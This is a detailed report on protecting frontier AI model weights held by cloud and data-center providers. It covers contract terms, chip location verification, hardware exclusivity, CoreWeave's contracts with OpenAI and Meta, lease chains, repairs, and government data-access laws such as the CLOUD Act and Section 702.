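A training run spread over several sites sends training updates, and sometimes the weights, between buildings. A clause on data at rest does not cover data moving between sites, and Microsoft's list of continuing transfers has a separate section on network transit. The contract should name every building used and every country the cables cross, and the developer should encrypt the traffic with keys that the network's operator does not hold. The draft SL5 security standard has a single-facility rule that is relevant to such runs.

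| Item | What the contract should name |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Every building that may store a copy, including automatic copies |
| Backups | A region if the developer encrypted them first, otherwise a building |
| Failed drives | The building where the provider must destroy them |
| Crash dumps | The building where engineers may examine them |
| Runs over several sites | Each building, and each country on the cable routes |
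| Telemetry | The types of data that may leave, and the countries that may receive them |

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A developer can visit a data center and record the identity of each accelerator. Between visits, it can check roughly where a machine is by measuring how quickly the machine responds to a message.

The developer sets up a computer, called a verifier, at a known location. The verifier sends the accelerator a random number and starts a timer. The accelerator signs the number with its own secret key and sends the result back. The verifier stops the timer and checks the signature.

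Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second. The message has to go out and back, so in a round-trip time t the accelerator can be no farther away than half the distance that light covers in that time:

maximum distance = 100,000 km per second × t

A reply after 1 millisecond means the accelerator is at most 100 km away, and after 10 milliseconds the limit is 1,000 km.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because cables rarely run straight, switches delay messages briefly, and the accelerator needs time to sign. Suppose an accelerator is 300 km away in a straight line but 450 km away by cable, and takes half a millisecond to sign. The signal takes 4.5 milliseconds to travel there and back, so the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds and the verifier can conclude only that the accelerator is within 500 km.

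Delay can therefore make a machine look farther away than it is, but never closer. A provider that has moved the accelerators to another continent could hide the move only by sending signals faster, and the speed of light leaves little room for that. Radio links and newer hollow-core fiber carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second. A verifier that suspects a well-equipped cheat should therefore multiply the reply time by 150,000 km per second instead, which places a machine that replies in 1 millisecond within 150 km.

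Random numbers and signatures are necessary because a cheat could otherwise put a small computer close to the verifier and have it answer for accelerators thousands of kilometers away. If the key is locked into the accelerator, the small computer cannot sign the reply itself. It has to forward each number to the accelerator and wait, so the measured time includes the whole journey. Because the numbers are random, the cheat cannot collect signed replies in advance. Like attestation, the check depends on the key staying in the accelerator. Someone who extracted the key could put a copy wherever the verifier expected the accelerator to be.

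The time a machine takes to reply to one verifier places it within a circle on the map. With several verifiers, the machine must be where the circles overlap, but that area can still cross a border. Berlin is less than 100 km from Poland, so a 1-millisecond reply to a verifier in Berlin does not prove that a machine is in Germany.

Confirming that an accelerator is in a particular building is much harder. To show that it is within 1 km, the verifier would need a reply within 10 microseconds, and signing alone can take longer than that. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a device that signed faster than expected would then seem closer than it was. The developer therefore still needs site visits, serial numbers and seals. Between visits, it can use signal delay to check that nobody has shipped the accelerators far away.

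The test locates the device that holds the key, but weights can be copied to other devices. An accelerator in Texas would pass every test while someone ran a stolen copy of its model in another country. The machines running the copy would never receive a challenge, because the developer would not know about them.

### Chip location checks in late 2026

Governments have a different reason to locate chips, which is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for improving enforcement. An error of a few hundred kilometers is often tolerable for this purpose, since enforcers usually need to know only whether a chip sold to one country has ended up in China.

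The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, had opposed it in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

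NVIDIA apparently took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, but NVIDIA's later actions are consistent with his account.

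In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. A year later the company announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use the software to verify the identity and location of NVIDIA products, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau will be able to audit the results. NVIDIA announced the rule just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls.

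The rule's announced purpose is government audits, but it could also help an AI developer that rents from an overseas neocloud if the developer can see the results. A developer should ask the provider to share the location records for its own cluster, and ask NVIDIA how the software determines location and how large its errors have been in tests at known sites. A signed reply from the chip is much better evidence than a report from a program on the provider's server, because the provider could alter the program.

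An operator can tamper with any of these schemes by disconnecting a chip or blocking its replies. The verifier then knows that something is wrong, but not where the chip has gone or whether the cause is an innocent network failure. Satellite positioning is not an easy substitute, because the signals are weak indoors and an operator could feed a receiver false ones.

Location checks also raise objections about privacy and control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, and argued that building in a remote "kill switch" would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. A location check does not need a kill switch, but buyers may reasonably worry that a government would ask for one next.

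For an AI developer, the main risk is an extra connection out of the cluster. Software that monitors performance as well as location could reveal the size and timing of a training run to another company. A compromised version could do more damage, since it would run on the same servers as the weights. The location check needs only a random number and a signature, which take up a few hundred bytes. The developer could route these messages through a gateway that accepts only that format and limits how many can leave each day. At one 500-byte reply per accelerator per hour, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send 1.2 gigabytes a day. Even if a thief could hide stolen data in every byte, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than four years.

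## What exclusive use of hardware covers

A promise of exclusive hardware keeps a provider's other customers off certain machines, but the provider's staff, the facility operator and parts suppliers can still reach those machines. An AI developer also has to find out exactly what the provider has reserved.

### Five degrees of exclusivity

A dedicated host is a whole server that runs only one customer's virtual machines. In a bare-metal cluster, the provider installs no hypervisor, and the customer installs its own operating system on every server. A dedicated region is a small copy of the provider's cloud, often in the customer's own building. A customer can also have a whole building or campus to itself. In colocation, an AI developer buys accelerators and puts them in someone else's building.

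| Arrangement | Owner of the machines | Administrator | Who can enter | What the customer usually still shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated host | Provider | Customer inside its virtual machines, provider below them | Staff of the provider and facility operator | Network, storage, management plane, staff, spare parts |
| Bare-metal cluster | Provider | Customer from the operating system up, provider for firmware and switches | The same, plus equipment vendors | Management plane, staff, spare parts, often storage |
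| Dedicated region on the customer's site | Provider | Provider, except for the customer's own accounts | Customer's staff and provider's technicians | Software updates, remote staff, spare parts |
| Whole building or campus | Usually the provider | As for bare metal | Staff of the provider and facility operator, and vendors | Management plane, remote staff, spare parts, outside cables |
| Developer's own accelerators | AI developer | AI developer, or a company it hires | Developer's staff, facility operator and hired technicians | Guards, power, cooling, cable routes, sometimes the hall |

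A contract can change any of these entries. Ownership and administration are separate. A developer that rents bare metal owns none of the hardware but decides who can log in to the operating system. The provider normally keeps control of the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server that can restart the machine or replace its firmware. Someone who controls it may be able to access the server at a level below the developer's operating system. A developer that owns its accelerators can take over that controller too, but it still needs guards and someone nearby to replace broken parts.

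Limits on administrators' access can protect a customer even on shared machines. AWS builds both shared and dedicated Nitro servers without an operator login, so paying for a dedicated host adds little protection against AWS's staff.

### Which attacks exclusivity stops

Exclusive use of a server stops attacks that require the attacker to rent space on the same machine. Some of these attacks exploit the caches that programs on a processor share, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. In 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow let one virtual machine read another's data from an Intel processor's cache. Other attacks break out of the software that separates tenants. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let a container take over its host with a three-line build file. On a shared GPU server, the attacker could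 then have reached other customers' models.

A frontier developer gains less from exclusive use of servers than a bank that rents part of a server, because a large training job normally uses every accelerator in each server and leaves no room for another tenant. The developer is more likely to share the storage system, network switches and management plane. Another tenant who found a flaw in a shared file system's access controls might read checkpoints without running a program on the training servers. A developer should therefore ask for its own storage and switches as well as its own servers.

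Other threats do not depend on neighbors. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on input from 21 experts, lists three techniques that defenders neglect:

- Tampering with chips, cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it.
- Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions.
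- Copying weights out of the building, including through the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers.

Exclusive use could make it easier to tamper with hardware before delivery. An attacker who knows that a shipment is going to a developer's dedicated building knows which equipment to target, whereas servers for a general cloud might be used by any customer. But a developer with a fixed set of machines can inspect them on arrival, which is hardly possible if its work moves between thousands of shared servers.

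The management network needs its own limits because the developer's monitoring of the main network may not cover it. A thief could send two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second management network in about four and a half hours. Management traffic is normally small, so the provider could cap how much of it leaves the building each day and give the developer the records.

### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI and Meta

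Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file their most important contracts, though they may leave out schedules and black out sensitive terms. These filings are the best public evidence of the terms frontier developers get.

In March 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced "dedicated compute capacity" for OpenAI's model training and services. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, a separate contract for bare-metal servers signed that May, defines reserved capacity as "exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". This wording gives OpenAI a right to a quantity and type of compute, but not to particular machines. The main text names no building. The order forms may name one, and may also cover switches and storage, but CoreWeave did not include the forms in the filing.

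CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, defines reserved capacity in the same words. OpenAI's other terms were noticeably better, perhaps because it was buying bare metal and running more of the software itself.

| | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
| Changes to the service | CoreWeave may change or remove features, and must make reasonable efforts to give notice | CoreWeave may make like-kind substitutions, but needs consent to change a technical specification |
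| CoreWeave's access to customer data | Where necessary to provide the service, or where the law requires it | Only to comply with the law or an official demand, with notice |
| Subcontractors | Meta must approve them | OpenAI must approve those with a material role, except CoreWeave's affiliates |
| Deletion | At Meta's request after the term, following a recovery period | A "zero retention" policy |

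The rule on like-kind substitutions lets CoreWeave exchange one server for another of the same model without asking, as long as the replacement does not reduce security or performance. This is sensible for a cluster where parts fail daily, but it soon makes the developer's list of machines out of date. The main text does not require CoreWeave to report the new serial numbers, although the maintenance policy, which is also missing from the filing, might require this.

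OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems by scanning them and trying to break in, as long as it takes reasonable precautions and promptly hands over the results. It could use these tests to find out whether another customer's machines can reach its own. The contract also protects any file that OpenAI creates in its environment. Unlike the definition in the ESCA's data-processing annex, this wording plainly includes weights.

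CoreWeave must also notify OpenAI if an unauthorized person enters a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody can show that the intruder took anything. The notice deadline is blacked out. The names of the approved subcontractors are also blacked out, so readers cannot tell whether this duty covers the landlords of CoreWeave's buildings.

If OpenAI later wants stricter security, the contract treats this as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave can refuse only if the request is technologically or commercially impracticable, but OpenAI must pay the cost plus a margin. A developer that expects to need stronger protection for its next model would do better to agree on the price at the start.

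### Who else is in the building

CoreWeave rents many of its buildings. In August 2025 it leased six data halls of 25 megawatts each from Applied Digital, a data center company. The lease, in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), gives CoreWeave access to the halls at all hours, while Applied Digital provides the guards, key cards and cameras. Applied Digital also maintains the liquid cooling, backup power and power distribution units, so its technicians have a regular reason to be near the machines.

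Under its exclusive lease, CoreWeave may let its own customers install computers in the halls without asking Applied Digital. The lease does not limit each hall to a single AI developer, so a developer that rents from CoreWeave and wants a hall to itself needs CoreWeave to promise that.

CoreWeave must order connections to outside carriers through Applied Digital, and these connections must pass through two "meet-me rooms", where the carriers' cables join CoreWeave's. Someone who tapped a cable there could record all the outgoing traffic it carries, so the developer should encrypt this traffic inside its own servers. Applied Digital also bills CoreWeave for the building's electricity. Monthly totals are far too coarse to reveal encryption keys, but more frequent readings could show when a training run starts or stops. A technician with access to the power equipment could also install a more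 precise sensor as a first step in a side-channel attack.

The filing omits the schedule with the detailed access rules and redacts the names of the security certifications Applied Digital must obtain. The deadline for obtaining them is not redacted. It is six months after the first hall opens, so a developer could train a model there for half a year before an outside assessor had certified the building. The building's location is also redacted, although Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) places two other buildings leased to CoreWeave in Ellendale, North Dakota.

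A site in Somerset, New York, has a longer chain of companies. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) describes the arrangement:

1. Somerset Operating Company owns the land and leases part of it to Terawulf Brookings.
2. Terawulf Brookings sublets that land to Akela Data, which owns the building.
3. Akela leases data center space to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company.
4. Fluidstack provides space and services to its customers, and some of the equipment may belong to those customers or to Google.

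Google supports the project financially and may have to take over the lease if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. It would then have to offer Fluidstack's largest customers continued use of the space for up to 12 months. In return, those customers would have to follow Google's security policies and let Google's representatives be present at all times.

This would help a customer that needed time to move, but Google also trains frontier models, so its staff could end up working beside a rival developer's accelerators. Before signing, a developer should ask who could take over each lease in the chain, and reserve the right to shut down its machines and remove its drives before a competitor takes control.

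TeraWulf (2025) left the underlying lease out of its filing, so the public cannot see who may enter the Somerset halls from day to day. Google signed another *Recognition Agreement* (2025) in September 2025, with Fluidstack and a subsidiary of Cipher Mining, a data center company. That November, Cipher Mining (2025) announced that Fluidstack would lease all 300 megawatts at its Barber Lake site in Texas. Fluidstack has the whole site, but Cipher still provides the physical security and power.

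Microsoft's deals with two newer cloud companies name the sites but leave the meaning of exclusivity unclear:

- Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025) promises "dedicated GPU infrastructure capacity" at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Microsoft could have its own hall under that description, or only its own servers in a shared one.
- IREN is installing clusters for Microsoft with 200 megawatts of computing load on a 750-megawatt campus in Childress, Texas, which leaves room for other customers. IREN agreed to buy GPUs and other equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, according to TechInformed (2025), so Microsoft is renting machines that belong to IREN.

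Even less is public about Anthropic's multiyear deal with CoreWeave. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that the deal covers several types of NVIDIA chip in US data centers. These details do not show whether Anthropic has a building, or even a network, to itself.

### Checking that nobody else is there

A developer can prove that its own machines are present much more easily than that anyone else's machines are absent. It can start with the list of device identities it needs for attestation. On bare metal, its software can also read the serial numbers of drives, network cards and memory modules, though altered firmware can report false ones.

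The developer can use the same inventory to check repaired servers. If a new accelerator has no repair ticket, the cause may be a clerical error, but the provider should be able to explain it the same day.

An inventory covers only the machines on the list, so the next step is to look for others on the network. Many training clusters use InfiniBand networks, in which a program called the subnet manager maps the connected devices. A developer that runs this program, or can read its map, can look for devices it does not recognize. The developer can also time transfers between its own servers while the cluster is otherwise idle. Unexplained slow periods may mean that another customer is using the same switches, although a faulty cable can also slow transfers.

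These tests are better at catching careless mistakes than deliberate evasion. A provider that controls the switches could hide a device from the map, and a passive tap on a cable would not appear on the map or slow the traffic.

Power readings are harder to fake if the developer has its own meter. Suppose a 25-megawatt hall contains 12,000 accelerators, each using 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power. They should draw about 24 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows 25 megawatts, the extra megawatt could be running another 500 accelerators. Cooling pumps and electrical losses would account for some of the difference, so the developer needs a baseline reading from a day when it inspected the hall. A small spying device would use too little power to show up on the meter.

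Inspectors can count the racks, compare labels with the inventory and follow the cables from each switch. They should also look at the storage room and the meet-me rooms, where sharing is more likely than in the racks. The main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does not mention visits by OpenAI's staff. A developer should have an express right to visit, including at short notice, and the provider should make sure its lease allows these visits.

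### Repairs and the end of the contract

Hardware reserved for one customer still needs frequent replacement parts. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators failed at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, it would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day. If only a quarter of them required a new part, technicians would replace more than 4,000 parts a year. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave supplies the technicians, and the two companies agree on a ticketing process for repairs.

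Providers usually keep a shared stock of spare parts. A network card from that stock may have been used in another customer's server, and a card removed from the developer's cluster may go to someone else. The risk depends on what the part can store without power.

| Part | What may remain on it | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Files, including old copies that ordinary deletion leaves behind | Destruction in the building |
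| Accelerator or memory module | Working data, usually for seconds or minutes | A waiting period without power before it leaves |
| Network card or management controller | Firmware, settings and sometimes keys | New firmware from a trusted copy, and new keys |
| Switch | Settings, logs and a partial map of the cluster | A full reset, or destruction if that fails |

Destroying every failed accelerator would be expensive, since each costs tens of thousands of dollars and the manufacturer may want it back under warranty. It is also mostly unnecessary, because the weights disappear from an accelerator's memory soon after the power goes off. Drives are much cheaper, so the developer can afford to have every failed drive destroyed.

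Firmware is a risk at the start of a contract as well as the end. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management controller's firmware and returned it. When the researchers rented the same server again, IBM had removed a user account they had added, but not the changed firmware. A malicious customer could have left a back door for the next tenant in the same way. IBM responded by reinstalling the factory firmware before giving a server to a new customer. A developer should ask its provider to do the same and check the firmware itself before loading any weights.

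If OpenAI fails to remedy a serious breach and CoreWeave terminates the contract, CoreWeave may sell the servers or set them up for another customer after a transition period. It must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling or transferring them. This requirement does not mention servers that CoreWeave keeps and sets up for another customer, though the zero-retention policy should cover them. In the Meta contract, CoreWeave has a similar right to reuse the servers, but deletes the data only if Meta asks. Either developer would be safer if it erased the drives and destroyed its root key itself before losing access.

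The provider's lease on the building can put the developer's data at risk even if the contract between provider and developer is sound. Under CoreWeave's lease, its landlord, Applied Digital, may send it a notice about equipment left in the halls after the lease ends. If CoreWeave does not remove the equipment within 30 days, Applied Digital may dispose of it as it likes. A bankrupt provider might easily miss that deadline, and the AI developer whose data was on the drives would have no rights under the lease because it was not a party to it.

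Google avoided that position at Somerset by making an agreement directly with the landlord, TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela. If Google's equipment is still there when Fluidstack's lease ends, Akela must let Google in to remove it, and the lease continues for up to 120 days. A developer that rents its machines could, with the provider's advance consent, ask the landlord for a similar right to enter and destroy the drives.

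## Government orders that override the contract

Every provider must obey binding government orders, whatever its contract says. Under the ESCA, for example, AWS may disclose a customer's content, or move it out of the EU, when such an order compels it to. An AI developer therefore needs to know which governments can give its provider orders, what the provider could hand over, and whether the developer would find out.

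Governments can also restrict a model itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. A similar order could stop a developer from using weights even if nobody had asked its provider to disclose them.

### How an American order reaches a server in Europe

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (18 U.S.C. § 2713). The Act reversed the result of a 2016 federal appeals court ruling that an American warrant could not make Microsoft hand over emails it stored in Dublin.

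Whether a provider must produce data therefore depends on its control over the data, not on the server's location. According to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), American courts look at how much legal and day-to-day control a company has over the evidence. A company with full control of both kinds will almost certainly have to produce the data. No court appears to have ruled on the sovereign products now on sale, so the last column of the table is inference.

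| Product | American company's legal control | American company's day-to-day control | Could an American order reach the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's European regions | Full | Full, though someone in Europe supervises remote logins | Yes |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Full, through ownership | Through European subsidiaries | Probably |
| Bleu | None through ownership | Supplies the software | Probably not, unless Microsoft has a way in |
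| Azure Local, disconnected | None | None | Not through Microsoft |

AWS could argue that its American parent has no practical way to get data from the European Sovereign Cloud. But courts have often ordered parent companies to produce documents that their subsidiaries hold, and Amazon could instruct the managers of companies it owns.

The CLOUD Act determines only how far an order reaches. The order itself comes under an older law, the Stored Communications Act, and investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of files. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The older law covers files that a customer sends to a provider and files that the provider's computers create by processing them, which fairly describes a checkpoint. It applies to services offered to the public, so a campus built for one developer might fall outside it.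 In that case, investigators could use an ordinary search warrant or subpoena. They might well want weights as evidence if, for example, one developer accused another of stealing its model.

A European provider with enough business in the United States can receive an American order too. Other countries also order companies to hand over data stored abroad. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that the French company OVHcloud stored in France, Britain and Australia, and in 2025 an Ontario judge refused to revoke it.

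### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for a year's surveillance, and a special court reviews them. The government can then direct providers to help. These directives are secret, so a customer would not normally learn of one. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

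In 2024 Congress required more companies to help, adding service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This could include a company that runs a data center for someone else.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates. The special surveillance court approved the latest set on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, so collection can run until March 2027. A company that refuses to help risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to the lawyer Elizabeth Goitein, quoted in McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). A provider could argue that the directives lapsed with the law, but in 2008 the court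 rejected much the same argument about an earlier statute.

If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after March 2027, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November some members of Congress wanted to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill (Baratta (2026), *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms and have long wanted a warrant requirement (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). That requirement would apply only to searches for Americans' communications, so it would not protect a European customer.

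The agencies may not use Section 702 to target an American developer, but they could target a European one if they expected to obtain foreign intelligence from its accounts. It is unclear whether they would treat model weights as something they may collect, because the court's orders are classified when issued.

### The ESCA's four steps

The ESCA sets out what AWS must do when a government body orders it to disclose a customer's content:

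1. AWS uses "every reasonable effort" to make the government ask the customer instead.
2. If the government still compels disclosure, AWS promptly notifies the customer so that the customer can go to court. If the law forbids this, AWS tries to get the prohibition waived.
3. AWS uses "all legally valid efforts" to challenge an order that conflicts with EU or member-state law, or that is overbroad or inappropriate.
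4. If all that fails, AWS discloses only the minimum amount of content that satisfies the order.

The first step often has a real chance of working in a criminal case, because since 2017 the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where practical. The step is much less likely to work with an intelligence agency, which would not want its target to know.

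The promise to notify also fails when a secrecy order applies. The developer's best remaining evidence is then its own log of requests to its HSM, which would show an unusual request but not identify any government behind it. A developer could at least ask AWS to notify it as soon as any secrecy order ends, a duty the ESCA implies but does not state plainly.

AWS would probably bring its challenge in an American court. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to change or cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, AWS would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the interests of the two countries. American judges have often ordered disclosure after doing so.

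The conflict with EU law is also less obvious for weights than for patient records. The EU's main restriction on foreign court orders, in Article 48 of its data protection regulation, covers only personal data. For other data, Article 32 of the EU Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. This rule protects trade secrets, among other interests, so it would help a developer to state in its contract that it treats its weights as trade secrets.

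The duty to disclose only the minimum would limit a speculative search of a bank's email much better than it would protect a model. If a government needed to run the model, the minimum would be a complete copy of the weights. AWS could withhold the rest of a 12-terabyte checkpoint and still hand over the two terabytes of weights.

AWS's European staff provide a further safeguard that depends less on American judges. Their employment terms require them to follow EU and member-state law, and AWS trains them to handle government orders and tells them about whistleblower protections. An executive in Seattle who wanted a secret copy would need help from someone in Europe who had good reasons to refuse. A refusal could cause delay and publicity, but Amazon would still have a legal duty to comply.

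The four steps apply only to orders for disclosure, not to government orders that AWS suspend an account, withhold updates or change its software. AWS also promises 12 months' notice before it closes the European region, unless the law requires the closure.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

The best-known public statement on these limits came from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, who testified on 10 June 2025 before a French Senate commission investigating public procurement. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, the questions concerned data that Microsoft received through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that, when a senator asked, Carniaux could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never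 go to American authorities without the French authorities' explicit agreement.

Carniaux added that this had never happened. Microsoft said it examines each order and resists those that are legally unfounded, but ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's representatives as conceding, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". This was an accurate account of the law, though critics treated it as a scandal, and a lawyer for AWS or Google would have had to give the same answer. The admission matters to buyers because few providers say this so clearly in their marketing.

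Providers argue that the risk is mostly theoretical. AWS says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, no request has led it to disclose to the US government any content that a business or government stored outside the United States. This is useful evidence about ordinary criminal cases but weaker evidence about intelligence demands, because American law lets companies report those only in broad ranges, and outsiders cannot check the claim against classified orders. The record also comes from years when most customers stored emails and databases, so it is limited evidence of how governments will treat frontier models.

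The U.S. Department of Justice says the CLOUD Act restored the law as it stood before the 2016 Microsoft decision. It argues that the Act gave investigators no new authority to acquire data and did not change which companies are subject to American jurisdiction. It also points out that the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that most EU countries have joined, requires its members to have a similar power over providers in their own territory. This is a good answer to the charge that the United States invented an unusual power, but it does not help a ministry that objects to any foreign government having access, however old or common the practice is.

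### Whether the developer's own key changes the outcome

Providers often recommend customer-held keys as protection against foreign orders. How much they help depends on what the order demands.

Suppose American investigators serve AWS with a warrant for a checkpoint stored in S3, and the root key is in the developer's own HSM outside AWS. AWS has to hand over the file but can supply only the encrypted version. The CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power to make providers decrypt data, according to JD Supra's account of a Justice Department white paper. HSF Kramer's *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act* (2019) adds that agreements with other countries under the Act neither require decryption nor stop a government from ordering it under its own laws. To read the file, the investigators would have to go to the developer, who would then know about the order and could fight it.

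That is a real improvement, but only if the HSM rejects the request. Most HSMs approve routine requests automatically. If an order made AWS send a request that appeared to come from the training job, the HSM would unlock the data key and AWS could decrypt the file. AWS might object that the law does not oblige it to send forged requests to its customer's equipment, and a court would have to decide. A developer can avoid this risk for archived weights by encrypting them before upload or by keeping its HSM disconnected. Neither precaution protects an American developer from an order addressed to the developer itself.

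For weights on a running cluster, the developer's root key makes almost no difference, because the accelerators already hold the weights in readable form. The outcome of a government order depends on whether the provider can read them. On a conventional server whose administrators can inspect memory, a court would probably find that the provider controls the data. AWS's statement that its staff have "no technical means" to read content on Nitro servers would give it a strong defense, because courts do not normally punish a company for failing to do the impossible. Confidential computing would give other providers the same defense. But no published ruling seems to settle whether a provider has "possession" of data that it cannot read on a machine it owns.

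A government could order the provider to change the machine. Many American surveillance laws require companies to give technical assistance, and the Supreme Court held in 1977 that a court could make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers. Courts have not settled how far this extends to writing new software. In 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request that year, and no appeals court ruled on either case.

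British law is clearer because it expressly allows the government to require changes. In early 2025 the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from customers in Britain.

Attestation gives a developer some chance of detecting altered software. But the signed reports depend on the chip makers Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are also American companies. An order forcing one of them to sign misleading reports would defeat the check. Such an order would be extraordinary, and there is no public evidence that a government has issued one.

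| What the order demands | Settled in American law | Still open to argument | Value of a customer-held root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored file that the provider cannot decrypt | The provider must hand over the encrypted file | Whether the provider must send a false request to the HSM | High, if the HSM refuses the request |
| Weights in a running cluster | The provider must hand over data it controls | Whether it controls memory that it cannot read | Almost none |
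| Altered software or help with access | Some laws require technical assistance | Whether a court can order new software that weakens security | None during a run, though attestation may reveal the change |

### Europe's rules on ownership and control

European governments cannot change American law, so they have started to regulate who owns and runs the cloud as well as where it is located. France's SecNumCloud qualification is the strictest well-established example. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes it as a set of technical and legal safeguards against demands from outside the EU. A qualification lasts three years, with annual audits, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026).

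The version that ANSSI published in 2022 requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. The provider must also be able to run the service without help from any non-EU supplier that could access customers' data. These rules address the two kinds of control that American courts consider. If no American company owns or runs a provider, it is much harder for those courts to reach the provider through one.

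Some services from the French companies OVHcloud, Outscale and Cloud Temple have qualified. S3NS has also qualified, although it runs on an American company's technology. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud could not qualify in its present form, because Amazon owns all of it.

SecNumCloud is reasonable protection against the CLOUD Act for sensitive French public data. It is less useful to an American AI developer, which can receive American orders directly and would be adding a provider subject to French orders. It also does not stop the American supplier from withholding software updates if the US government orders it to.

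The European Commission uses a graded test when it buys cloud services. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, rates a cloud on eight objectives, including legal exposure, operations, technology and supply chain, from level 0 (no sovereignty) to level 4 (full EU control). A buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and then compare bids by a weighted score. Supply chain counts for 20% of that score and legal exposure for only 10%, so without minimum levels a provider could make up for weak protection against foreign law by scoring well elsewhere.

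On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set EU-wide sovereignty criteria and give public authorities procurement tools to reduce their dependence on foreign providers. EU governments aim to adopt it in the last quarter of 2027. According to a progress report, the intention is to keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The Act's effect will depend largely on whether "sovereign" comes to require European ownership, as in France, or whether local staff and data will be enough for most contracts.

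The US government opposes this trend. In a cable dated 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to contest foreign rules based on objections to the CLOUD Act, and to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December. The cable named SecNumCloud, the proposed EU act and debates in Malaysia. Rubio argued that governments were using concerns about American data law to support policies that could disadvantage American companies, and wrote that the CLOUD Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) and EconoTimes both relay Reuters' account of the cable.

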